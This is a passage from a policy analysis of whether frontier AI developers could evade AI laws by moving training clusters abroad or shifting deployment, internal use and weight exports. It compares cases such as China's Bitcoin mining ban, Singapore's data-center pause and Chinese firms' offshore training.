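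California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require more than that proposal did, including a published safety framework. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also share the cost of New York's new oversight office, but the law doesn't specify the amount.

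The leading developers already do much of what the two laws require. The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's text describe safety frameworks as established industry practice, and a developer can satisfy the reporting duty with the "system card" it publishes for a new model. Complying therefore adds less cost than the legal duties suggest.

Fines could cost more than the paperwork, but they are hard to predict. California can fine developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds it legally unclear what would count as a violation. A cautious company may therefore spend more on lawyers.

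### One developer's calculation

Suppose an American developer is considering a new foreign site for training runs of 10²⁷ operations. It needs about 170,000 H100e and 130 megawatts. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

1. The developer releases four frontier models a year, and each costs €1.4 million to assess under EU rules. At $1.15 to the euro, that is $6.5 million a year.
2. Reporting to California and New York costs $815,500 a year each, or $1.6 million together.
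3. New York charges the developer $2 million a year towards its oversight office. This is a guess.
4. Moving frees the developer from all these duties. This is far too generous, because the laws would mostly still apply.
5. The developer bears the full cost of any delay, and that cost is 1.3 times the Carnegie figure because the site is 1.3 times as large.

The developer would save about $10 million a year. Over twelve years, discounted at 6%, the saving is worth about $85 million.

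| Item | Effect on the developer over the life of the site |
|---|---|
| Avoids all the paperwork | +$85 million |
| Avoids it, if compliance really costs five times as much | +$425 million |
| Site opens three months later than an American one | −$230 million |
| Site opens a year later | −$705 million |
| Chooses the UAE, on pre-war figures | +$455 million |
| Chooses the UAE, short war | −$220 million |
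| Chooses the UAE, prolonged war | −$1,015 million |

Delay costs about $77 million a month at first, so a delay of about five weeks would cancel the whole saving. If compliance costs five times as much, the developer breaks even at a delay of about five and a half months. A typical British site would open ten months later than an American one.

Renting an existing foreign cluster would avoid the construction delay, but the saving would still be trivial. At the Carnegie model's starting prices, a cluster this size rents for around $3 billion a year, so the saving would disappear if a foreign provider charged 0.3% more than an American one.

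Moving becomes less worthwhile as a developer moves more of its work, because the cost of delay grows with the number of chips, while paperwork costs depend mainly on how many models the company releases. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's research and development used about 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A year's delay in replacing that much capacity would cost around $3.6 billion, but the paperwork saving would stay the same.

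The inputs are rough and leave out things the developer might value, such as keeping its safety plans secret or escaping a hostile regulator. But compliance would have to cost about eight times as much as estimated to match the cost of a one-year delay.

### Rules that delay or forbid training

A law that stops a cluster from running can cost a developer far more than one that requires reports about it. If the same developer had to leave its chips idle for three months each year while it waited for a training licence, it would lose about $780 million a year at the starting rental price. Opening a foreign site a year late would be a one-time cost of less than that.

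In practice, the developer could use the waiting chips for experiments or rent them out. If it recovered nine-tenths of their value, the loss would fall to about $78 million a year, or roughly $650 million over twelve years. That is still close to the cost of a year's delay, so even a fairly mild licensing system could change the decision about whether to move if it regularly delayed large training runs.

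No such system is in force in the United States, but legislators have considered rules that go beyond paperwork. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. It would also have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so the rules could also have reached a developer renting an American cluster through its computing supplier.

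The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would combine transparency duties with independent verification for the largest developers. PolicyRisk puts the thresholds at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation left unresolved for a year could therefore cost $365 million, far more than the paperwork would cost.

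Moving the training run might not help, since the bill's reporting duty applies when a developer deploys a model. A developer gains most from moving if a law restricts training but not deployment. If a law banned large training runs, a developer might accept years of delay to train elsewhere, provided the US government didn't block the move.

### Power shortages and local opposition

Companies may build abroad even if AI law never changes, because American sites are getting harder to power. Connecting a new power source to the American grid took an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. North American buyers wait more than two years on average for the large transformers that connect power lines of different voltages.

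Many developers have responded by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. In Carnegie's sample of large American projects, those relying mainly on their own power took an average of 13 months to start operating, compared with 25 for those relying on the grid. But turbines are also in short supply. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028, and gas turbines are hard to scale to the multi-gigawatt sites now planned.

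The power shortage varies so much by region that moving to another state is usually easier than moving abroad. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) forecast data center demand in 2030 as a share of each region's generating capacity. Oregon's share exceeds 0.25, the level at which a region may need new transmission lines or backup supply, and Virginia's is near it. Texas stays below 0.10. The forecast covers six large companies, whose plans were inferred partly by running language models over corporate and news documents, so the ranking of regions is more useful than the exact numbers.

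Texas also connects new power plants in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country. It lets them start before all the grid upgrades are finished and tells them to cut output when lines are overloaded. In May 2026, U.S. Senator Schiff introduced the *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026*, which would require a federal rule on connecting very large electricity users.

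Foreign grids are often no better than American ones. Ireland, which has long attracted American technology companies with low taxes, has a grid stress score close to 0.5 in the forecast by Chen and colleagues, about twice the stress threshold. South Korea expects to finish one major transmission line eight years late. In Northumberland, England, a 720-megawatt data center should take about nine years to reach full capacity. Finland, Canada and parts of Australia look more promising because they have room for new renewable or hydroelectric power.

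Local opposition could be harder to avoid than a wait for a grid connection. By June 2026, legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma had proposed bills to block new data centers, and officials in many cities and counties had suggested similar measures. Residents worry about electricity prices, the environment and jobs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the American building boom as a product of "jurisdictional arbitrage", because companies avoid obstacles by choosing friendly states. Companies can keep doing this only while enough states remain willing to host data centers.

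A national moratorium would close off that option. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed one by June 2026, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought it unlikely to take effect. A moratorium would leave existing clusters running but send growth abroad. About half of all AI compute ever sold was sold in the past nine months. If the total doubled again in the next nine months and every new chip went overseas, the American share could fall from 72% to about 36%. The decline would be slower in practice, because foreign sites take years to build and a moratorium might exempt projects already under construction.

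## Has computing moved because of rules before?

Governments have pushed large amounts of computing across borders several times. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the industry recovered within about six months, mostly in other countries. When Singapore paused new data centers, neighboring Johor, in Malaysia, became the region's biggest market for them. Chinese companies have trained AI models abroad because of American limits on chips. No frontier developer has left a country over its AI laws, so these cases are mainly useful for working out which kinds of computing can move and why.

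### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining machines repeatedly guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever solves it first earns new bitcoins. Each machine guesses independently, so it needs cheap electricity and an ordinary internet connection but no fast link to other machines. Miners measure computing power as "hashrate", in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of guesses per second.

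Bitcoin mining is large enough to compare with AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* estimates that mining uses 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. That is an average of almost 16 gigawatts, about the same as the combined IT power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database of large AI data centers.

China had 75.5% of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019, and its share was already falling when the government banned mining in June 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) found that global hashrate, the total computing power used for mining, fell by 38% that month, roughly China's share before the ban. Declared mining in mainland China fell to almost nothing.

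The first three columns of figures below come from Cambridge's data, including the later update in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The last column is an industry estimate by the mining services company Luxor, from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), so small differences between it and the other columns mean little.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
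|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Roughly 38% | About 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | About 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The American share doubled in four months, but that exaggerates how much moved there. If 38% of the network had switched off and nobody elsewhere had added a machine, the American share would still have risen from 16.8% to about 27% (16.8 ÷ 0.62). The smaller total therefore accounts for more than half of the American increase and about half of Kazakhstan's.

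The rest was real growth. American hashrate went from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. Some of the added machines were probably new orders unrelated to China, since American mining had been growing quickly before the ban. Global hashrate was almost back to its old level by late December and set a record in February 2022.

Many Chinese miners may never have left. Data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance showed no mining in China in July and August, then 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Centre thinks it more likely that miners had carried on secretly, using foreign proxy servers to disguise their location, and stopped hiding it once the danger seemed to have passed. Proxy servers can't fully explain the data, because they don't lower the total hashrate, which collapsed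 in June. Perhaps many machines stopped for a few weeks and then restarted in China.

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is still in force, but mining continues there. According to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, China had 14% of global hashrate in October 2025 by one estimate and 15–20% by another. Miners in Xinjiang were using electricity that the region could not send elsewhere. Canaan, the second-largest maker of mining machines, earned 30% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 3% in 2022.

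Miners who moved to Kazakhstan soon ran into problems. The country had repeated power cuts by the end of 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022. The government raised taxes on miners, began closing unregistered sites, and later rationed miners' electricity. By 2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten countries for mining.

A frontier developer could not do most of what the miners did. Miners could unplug their machines, ship them and restart them in small groups wherever someone had spare power. They could also hide, whereas a campus that uses hundreds of megawatts and appears in satellite images is almost impossible to conceal. A miner who is offline for two months loses two months of income, but a developer may also fall behind its competitors. Still, the ban shows that computing can move even when it is large. A government forbade mining outright, other countries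 had power available, and by the end of the year much of the world's mining capacity was running somewhere else.

### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

By 2021 Singapore had more than 70 data centers with a total capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, trade minister Gan told parliament in *Written reply to PQ on data centres*. It has little land and imports most of its energy. From 2019 to 2022 Singapore paused data center growth to study how to manage it within its climate commitments, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information in *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency*.

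Companies instead built in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor went from almost no data center capacity in 2020 to around 80% of Malaysia's total in 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a regional economic research office. In *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*, Yaacob (2026) reports a property consultancy's estimate that Johor's capacity grew from 94 megawatts in 2023 to 1,110 in the first half of 2026. Johor now has more capacity than all of Singapore had in 2021.

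These figures show new construction going elsewhere. The pause did not require operating data centers in Singapore to close or move their servers across the strait. The shift was also much slower than in the Bitcoin case, and most of the growth came after the pause had ended.

That timing makes it hard to say how much the pause caused. Some delay is normal because data centers take years to plan and build, but the AI boom began in the meantime and raised demand everywhere. Johor also had cheap electricity, plenty of water and tax incentives, and it was close enough to Singapore to use its undersea cables and engineers. AMRO adds that both American and Chinese companies saw Malaysia as neutral ground. The pause probably explains why companies chose Johor over Singapore better than it explains why they built so much.

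Singapore only partly lifted its restrictions in 2022. New projects have to meet sustainability requirements that AMRO thinks may not be economical for hyperscalers. BusinessToday's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (August 2026) reported that Singapore had provisionally awarded another 200 megawatts, far less than companies had applied for. The credit rating agency Fitch expected much of the unmet demand to go to Johor.

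Johor has since become stricter. It rejected about 30% of data center applications between June and October 2024, mostly because the operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. According to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026), Johor banned two especially water-intensive types of data center in late 2025, and residents protested against a complex there in 2026. Some investors are now looking at Thailand, which already has 859 megawatts of data center capacity under construction. Kazakhstan stopped welcoming miners even more quickly. A developer that moves to a country for its light rules can't assume they will stay light after it builds a large, water-intensive data center there.

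This is probably the best model for where new clusters would go under an American moratorium on data centers. They would likely go to places with power and good connections, perhaps just over the Canadian border.

The first problem for a developer that wanted to train in Johor today would be finding room. Only 0.7% of the space in Johor's colocation data centers, which rent to outside companies, was vacant in early 2026. Another 602 megawatts of capacity was under construction, less than half the power of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

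### Chinese developers training in Southeast Asia

AI training itself has moved. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times story carried by the Irish Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge. They said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

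The companies typically leased data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and ran, so they did not have to export or import anything. American rules allowed this. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* described a much larger plan, first reported by the Wall Street Journal. ByteDance intended to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. That would be roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100e, about what a developer would need to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days at 8-bit precision.

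DeepSeek trained in China rather than abroad. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips there before the export bans, and Huawei stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters to help it use Chinese chips. Companies that trained abroad still had to do some training in China. China does not let them take private data out of the country, so they have to adapt models to Chinese clients' own records there. These companies were also using more Chinese chips to run finished models.

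The US government closed the gap in stages. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, but it did not stop them from renting chips. It also let legitimate data center operators keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which had drawn attention to the practice. On 12 November, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules.

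*New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam, 2026) and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported the new controls four days later. ByteDance's planned cluster would exceed the November rule's threshold more than a hundredfold. It is too early to know how many Chinese training runs will have to stop or move again.

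Chinese developers therefore had about 19 months between the H20 restriction and the rule against the workaround. This fits the game of evasion and extension that Lancieri and colleagues describe, but 19 months is long enough to train several generations of AI models.

The case is strong evidence that a company can keep its headquarters in one country and train competitive models in another, but much weaker evidence that developers will move to avoid safety rules. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted better chips, and China's rules on generative AI still applied to any model they offered to the public at home. An American developer that left the United States would instead be moving away from the largest supply of chips.

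### Smuggled chips

Some Chinese buyers got smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and more than the capacity of the DayOne site in Malaysia. About three-quarters of the smuggled compute arrived in 2025.

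Most of the uncertainty is about undetected smuggling. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, but courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The true total is near the bottom of the range if investigators have found most of the trade, but if they have found only a small part, smuggling may have supplied more of China's AI compute than legal imports and domestic production combined.

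Even by the low estimate, AI chips can cross borders in large numbers against the wishes of the government that controls them. Redwood Research's point that smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand also needs some qualification. In the biggest alleged scheme, employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company and a network of brokers.

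But smuggling works because the buyers are hard to identify and the chips end up in many hands. A frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, with technical support from Nvidia and a steady supply of replacements. It would also have to explain the cluster's new location to its investors, customers and several thousand employees. The smuggling figures are better evidence that China can add to its compute than that an American company could move its own abroad.

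### xAI's gas turbines

The shortest move may be the most relevant to how developers behave. In 2024 xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, opened its first Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, before the local grid could supply enough power. It made up the shortfall with gas turbines on trailers. The county health department treated these as temporary and at first did not require an air pollution permit. By spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs and argued that the company was breaking the federal Clean Air Act. That July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

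The original building of xAI's second cluster, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, Tennessee, but the company put turbines for it across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators there allowed temporary turbines to run for up to a year without a permit. Mississippi therefore regulates turbines that power chips in Tennessee.

The Clean Air Act applies in both states, and environmental groups dispute the Mississippi exemption as well. Crossing the state line therefore changed the enforcer more than the rules. It's unclear how much the permits mattered to the decision, because the Southaven property was a former power plant and would have been attractive anyway.

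Still, a developer has clear reasons to do this. The company got power sooner without giving up its site, staff or chip supply. The Carnegie estimates suggest that delaying a large cluster by a few months costs far more than complying with today's frontier AI laws. Developers are therefore likely to go to some trouble to avoid a rule that delays their electricity, but to tolerate one that requires them to publish a safety framework.

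### What makes computing mobile

The table compares the cases with an attempt to move a frontier cluster out of the United States.

| Case | Can the hardware move? | Does it need fast links? | Is it easy to see? | Whose permission matters? | Does it depend on a few suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Yes, in small batches | No | Not if scattered | The host country's | Yes, but they could sell abroad |
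| Singapore to Johor | Companies built new sites instead | Varies by customer | Yes | Malaysia's, and the US government's for some chips | Yes, for AI chips |
| Chinese offshore training | Developers rented chips already there | Yes, within each cluster | Partly, because others owned the chips | The US government's | Yes, mainly Nvidia |
| Chip smuggling | Yes | Not in transit | Often not | The US government's, which smugglers evade | Yes, mainly Nvidia |
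| xAI's turbines | Yes, on trailers | No | Yes | State and local regulators' | Yes, turbines are scarce |
| Frontier cluster leaving the US | Servers can, but the site can't | Yes | Yes | The US government's and the host's | Yes, mainly Nvidia and TSMC |

Frontier chips are about as portable as cryptocurrency mining machines. A rack of Nvidia's recent servers weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, but trucks and aircraft can carry it. However, a developer can't move the building, substation and network that make thousands of racks work as one machine. It would need a similar site ready at the destination, and few exist.

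Unlike Bitcoin mining, AI training needs fast links between chips, though this difference may be shrinking. If methods like DiLoCo work at frontier scale, a developer could spread a run over several medium-sized sites, which would make training a little more like mining. Training would not be much easier to hide, because each site would still need tens of thousands of H100e and the power to run them, and researchers already find sites of that size.

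The visibility of data centers matters only if some government wants to intervene. Data centers went up in Johor in plain view, and nobody with the power to stop them objected. Newspapers reported on ByteDance's leases in 2025, a year before American officials restricted the leases.

Bitcoin mining depended on a few suppliers, as frontier training does, but that did not stop it from moving. A handful of companies with Chinese roots make most of the world's mining machines. When China banned mining, it let those companies keep making and selling the equipment, so miners elsewhere could still buy it. If Beijing had also stopped the exports, the network would probably not have recovered by December.

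The most important difference is therefore whether the government that makes the rules also controls the supply of hardware. Singapore had no control over the servers that went to Johor. China could have restricted mining machines but chose not to. The United States can restrict advanced chips almost everywhere, and it did so against Chinese developers once it decided that renting abroad had gone too far. An American developer that moved abroad to avoid American rules would still need chips from suppliers the US government can control. A European developer that moved its training to Texas to avoid a European rule would not have this problem, because the EU doesn't decide where Nvidia can sell its chips.

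## Is arbitrage then confined to deployment and release?

According to the concentration argument, a developer that can't easily move its training runs can still engage in regulatory arbitrage, mostly through its decisions about what to do with the finished model. These decisions are much easier to change than the location of a cluster, but most of them let a developer avoid fewer duties than one might expect, because the frontier AI laws mostly apply where a developer sells its model or has its offices. The main exception is the decision to keep a model for internal use.

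| Choice | How easily can a developer change it? | What it can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Which markets to enter, and when | Within days, in either direction | Nearly all duties that depend on offering the model there |
| Which version or features to offer | Within days for a switched-off feature, longer for a separately post-trained version | Duties tied to that feature |
| Whether to publish the weights | Easily, but it can't take them back | Probably US export licensing, and some EU paperwork for less capable models |
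| From which country to serve users | Within weeks, if it can rent chips there | Local rules on data centers, but few AI laws |
| Whether to keep the model for internal use | At any time before release | Duties that begin at release |

### Markets, features, servers and weights

Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, is an example of a developer choosing its markets. It gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights over the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the models. Meta could reverse this policy by editing the licence, but it had no practical way to stop a European from downloading a copy that someone else had posted.

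A developer can also enter a market with a reduced product. Meta's AI assistant reached 41 European countries in March 2025, about nine months after regulators' objections delayed it. Europeans could at first only chat with it in text, although Americans could already use it to make images.

Serving users from another country helps much less. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority disagreed and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's foreign servers made the order harder to enforce, but the company was still subject to the law.

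OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019. In the EU, the developer of an open model can be exempt from some documentation duties and from appointing a representative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that these exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer would gain nothing from them.

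Publication matters more under American export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules exempt software that is already widely available. A developer that has published its weights probably needs no licence when a foreigner downloads them.

Governments can still control deployment. The US government's most drastic action against a frontier developer so far was its June 2026 order to Anthropic, which stopped the company from offering two finished models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the government then let Anthropic offer one of them, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations. On the same day, another developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

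### Keeping a model for internal use

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as a company developing a model and using it only inside the company. Staff might use the model to write software, run experiments or generate training data for the next model. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. OpenAI did not suggest that regulation was the reason, but a developer could delay a release in the same way to postpone a legal duty.

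In the EU, much depends on when a company "places" a model on the market. According to the European Commission, a company does this when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether through an online interface, a download, a cloud service or a product that contains it. The Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for other people, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

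It is hard to say how much internal use that covers, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats the question as open. If an American developer's staff use an unreleased model only to prove theorems and test new training methods, the Act's exclusion for research and development probably applies. If the same model also screens European customers' accounts for misuse and closes some of them, it affects those customers' rights, and the company probably has duties under the Act.

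Most internal use falls between these cases. If the model writes code for a chatbot that the company sells in Europe, the company could argue that the model isn't essential because its engineers could have written the code themselves. A regulator could answer that the company now produces far more code than its engineers could write. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

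Some duties begin well before release. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵-operation threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. A 100-day run of 5×10²⁷ operations would pass that threshold in less than five hours, after 0.2% of the work. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the two weeks would probably start before the run does.

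However, the Commission describes this as a duty to report models that the developer will place on the EU market. A developer that has decided to sell in Europe must therefore report early, but one that has not decided, or says it has not, can argue that it may wait. The Commission would have difficulty proving what a company in San Francisco intended.

A developer gains less by waiting if it eventually sells the model in Europe, because it must then document the development process and assess risks that arose during development. This lets the Commission look back at the months of internal use. The Commission cannot do this if the model never leaves the company, for example because it is used only to generate training data for a smaller model that is released.

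California deals with internal use more directly. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office can keep the summaries from the public. Developers do not have to publish a report on a new model until they make the model available to someone outside the company.

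A Californian developer can therefore use a powerful model for months without the public knowing about it. During that time the state knows only what is in the developer's own assessment, though it would know even less if the law applied only from release.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach, but only for models with some link to New York. If a developer trained a model in Texas and let only its Californian staff use it, New York's law might not apply until release. The developer could arrange this by blocking access from its New York office, without moving any chips. It would gain very little, since California imposes nearly the same duties.

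The table follows a San Francisco developer that trains a model in Texas in early 2027, uses it internally from June and begins selling it in December.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Notification, if the developer intends to sell the model in the EU | Existing safety framework applies | Probably nothing for this model |
| Staff use the model, June to November | Unsettled, depending on the use | Periodic risk summaries and incident reports | Similar duties if the model operates in New York |
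| Customers get the model in December | Full duties if the developer sells it in the EU | Public report on the model | Public report if New Yorkers can use it |

Export controls can interrupt internal use too. The June 2026 order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the government did not exempt them for Mythos 5 until two weeks later. According to Mayer Brown, a broad reading of the order could require a company to get a licence before foreign employees work on its AI systems, even inside the United States. A company that keeps a model in-house avoids the duties that begin at release, but the government can still restrict the model's use.

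### Weights cross borders more easily than clusters

If a frontier model has 2 trillion parameters and stores each in 8 bits, its weights take up 2 terabytes. A developer could send them abroad in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and a few dozen chips at the other end could run a copy.

Publishing the weights gives everyone that option, including people in countries that could never have trained the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that developers can't recall a published model, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. A government that restricted large training runs at home would therefore still have to deal with models trained elsewhere and then published.

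Companies can also build on weights published in another country. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor released Composer 2, which it had built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute used to train the finished model came from the original, and the rest came from its own training.

The EU's guidance would treat a modification that large as a new model. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. But if a model took 5×10²⁷ operations to train, another company could add up to 1.7×10²⁷, more than three times what Grok 4 took, without becoming a provider under the guidance.

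The original developer can't use this allowance for its own model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by or on behalf of the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that pre-trained a model in Texas and post-trained it in Norway would still have one model and one set of EU duties.

### Exporting weights under US law

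Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. A developer can therefore generally send unpublished weights to an allied country without a licence, though the EAR's restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and military uses may still apply.

The repealed control would have been a more serious obstacle to training abroad. King & Spalding explain that it also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. If a developer had trained a large closed model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips, the American rules would have applied to the weights as well as the chips. The US government never enforced the control, but it could write a similar one.

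The Commerce Department could also send another letter like the one Anthropic received. The legal basis for that letter is doubtful. The department relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but demanded a licence for foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security could instead use a temporary category on the export control list, so that every developer would know which models need a licence.

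An order that stopped a developer from sending its weights abroad would probably be easier to defend than the Anthropic order, where the main doubt is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. According to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology, because the weights and the model's design together are the working model. This matters for relocation because a developer that splits its training between countries has to move unfinished weights across a border.

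The developer might respond that the First Amendment protects weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. The government would be in a much weaker position after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of published weights and thinks export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

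The supply of open models could also shrink. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled they would rein in such models. China was apparently considering export restrictions on its own AI technology. If it adopted them, a company like Cursor might be unable to build on the next Chinese model.

### Moving the next cluster, or only the later training

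A developer could keep its existing clusters in place and build the next one abroad. Suppose it has 1 million H100e in the United States and quadruples its compute in a year, roughly what Epoch AI expected of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. If it put a quarter of the 3 million new H100e abroad, it would have 750,000 there, more than the Nusajaya site in Malaysia. That would be enough for a run of 5×10²⁷ operations in about 110 days. Its American capacity would still more than triple, so it would not look as if it were leaving the country.

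This is a good reply to the concentration argument over several years, and the November rule's exemption for American companies makes the strategy easier in countries such as Malaysia. But the strategy is slow. A British site that a developer approved today would typically open in late 2029, and a developer that wanted capacity sooner would have to find someone willing to rent it out. The chips would also arrive in stages, so the US government could impose a licence requirement after the developer had paid for the building.

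Moving only the later stages of training would be quicker. Suppose Congress required a licence for training runs above 10²⁷ operations and counted only operations done in the United States. A developer could stop at 9×10²⁶ operations, send the unfinished weights to another country and do the remaining 4.1×10²⁷ there. That would take about 680,000 H100e for 100 days. If much of the remaining work were reinforcement learning, the developer could spread a large part of it over several smaller sites.

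Congress could prevent this by counting all the compute that goes into a model, wherever an American company uses it. The EU's threshold already refers to cumulative compute, and California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But regulators would have to read such wording quite broadly. Caputo warned in early 2025 that unless they did, the EU's threshold might miss the real source of a model's abilities, because developers were gaining more from methods other than pre-training.

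Arbitrage is therefore not strictly confined to deployment and release. If developers use a larger share of a model's compute after pre-training, they could move more of its training abroad without finding one huge foreign cluster, although under today's laws they would gain almost nothing by doing so.

### Lobbying instead of leaving

A developer that dislikes a rule can also try to change it, and lobbying is cheap compared with computing. In August 2025, technology investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It opposes strict state AI laws. By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay in opening a new site with 170,000 H100e would cost one developer about the same amount.

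New York's law shows what companies can hope to gain without moving anything. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Hochul, who negotiated changes with the legislature, and the final version lowered the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

In 2026, companies that use open models also lobbied, in a campaign against restrictions that some American officials had suggested for Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, which describes the campaign, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that the campaign went too far because these models also need rules to reduce their risks.

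Lancieri and colleagues argue that efforts to limit regulatory arbitrage have to be weighed against fragmentation, in which each country makes its own rules. Moving abroad may only add another country's laws to the ones a developer already follows. Lobbying can leave the developer with fewer sets of rules, if it persuades New York to copy California or Congress to override both. This may matter more to a large developer than lighter rules in a single place.

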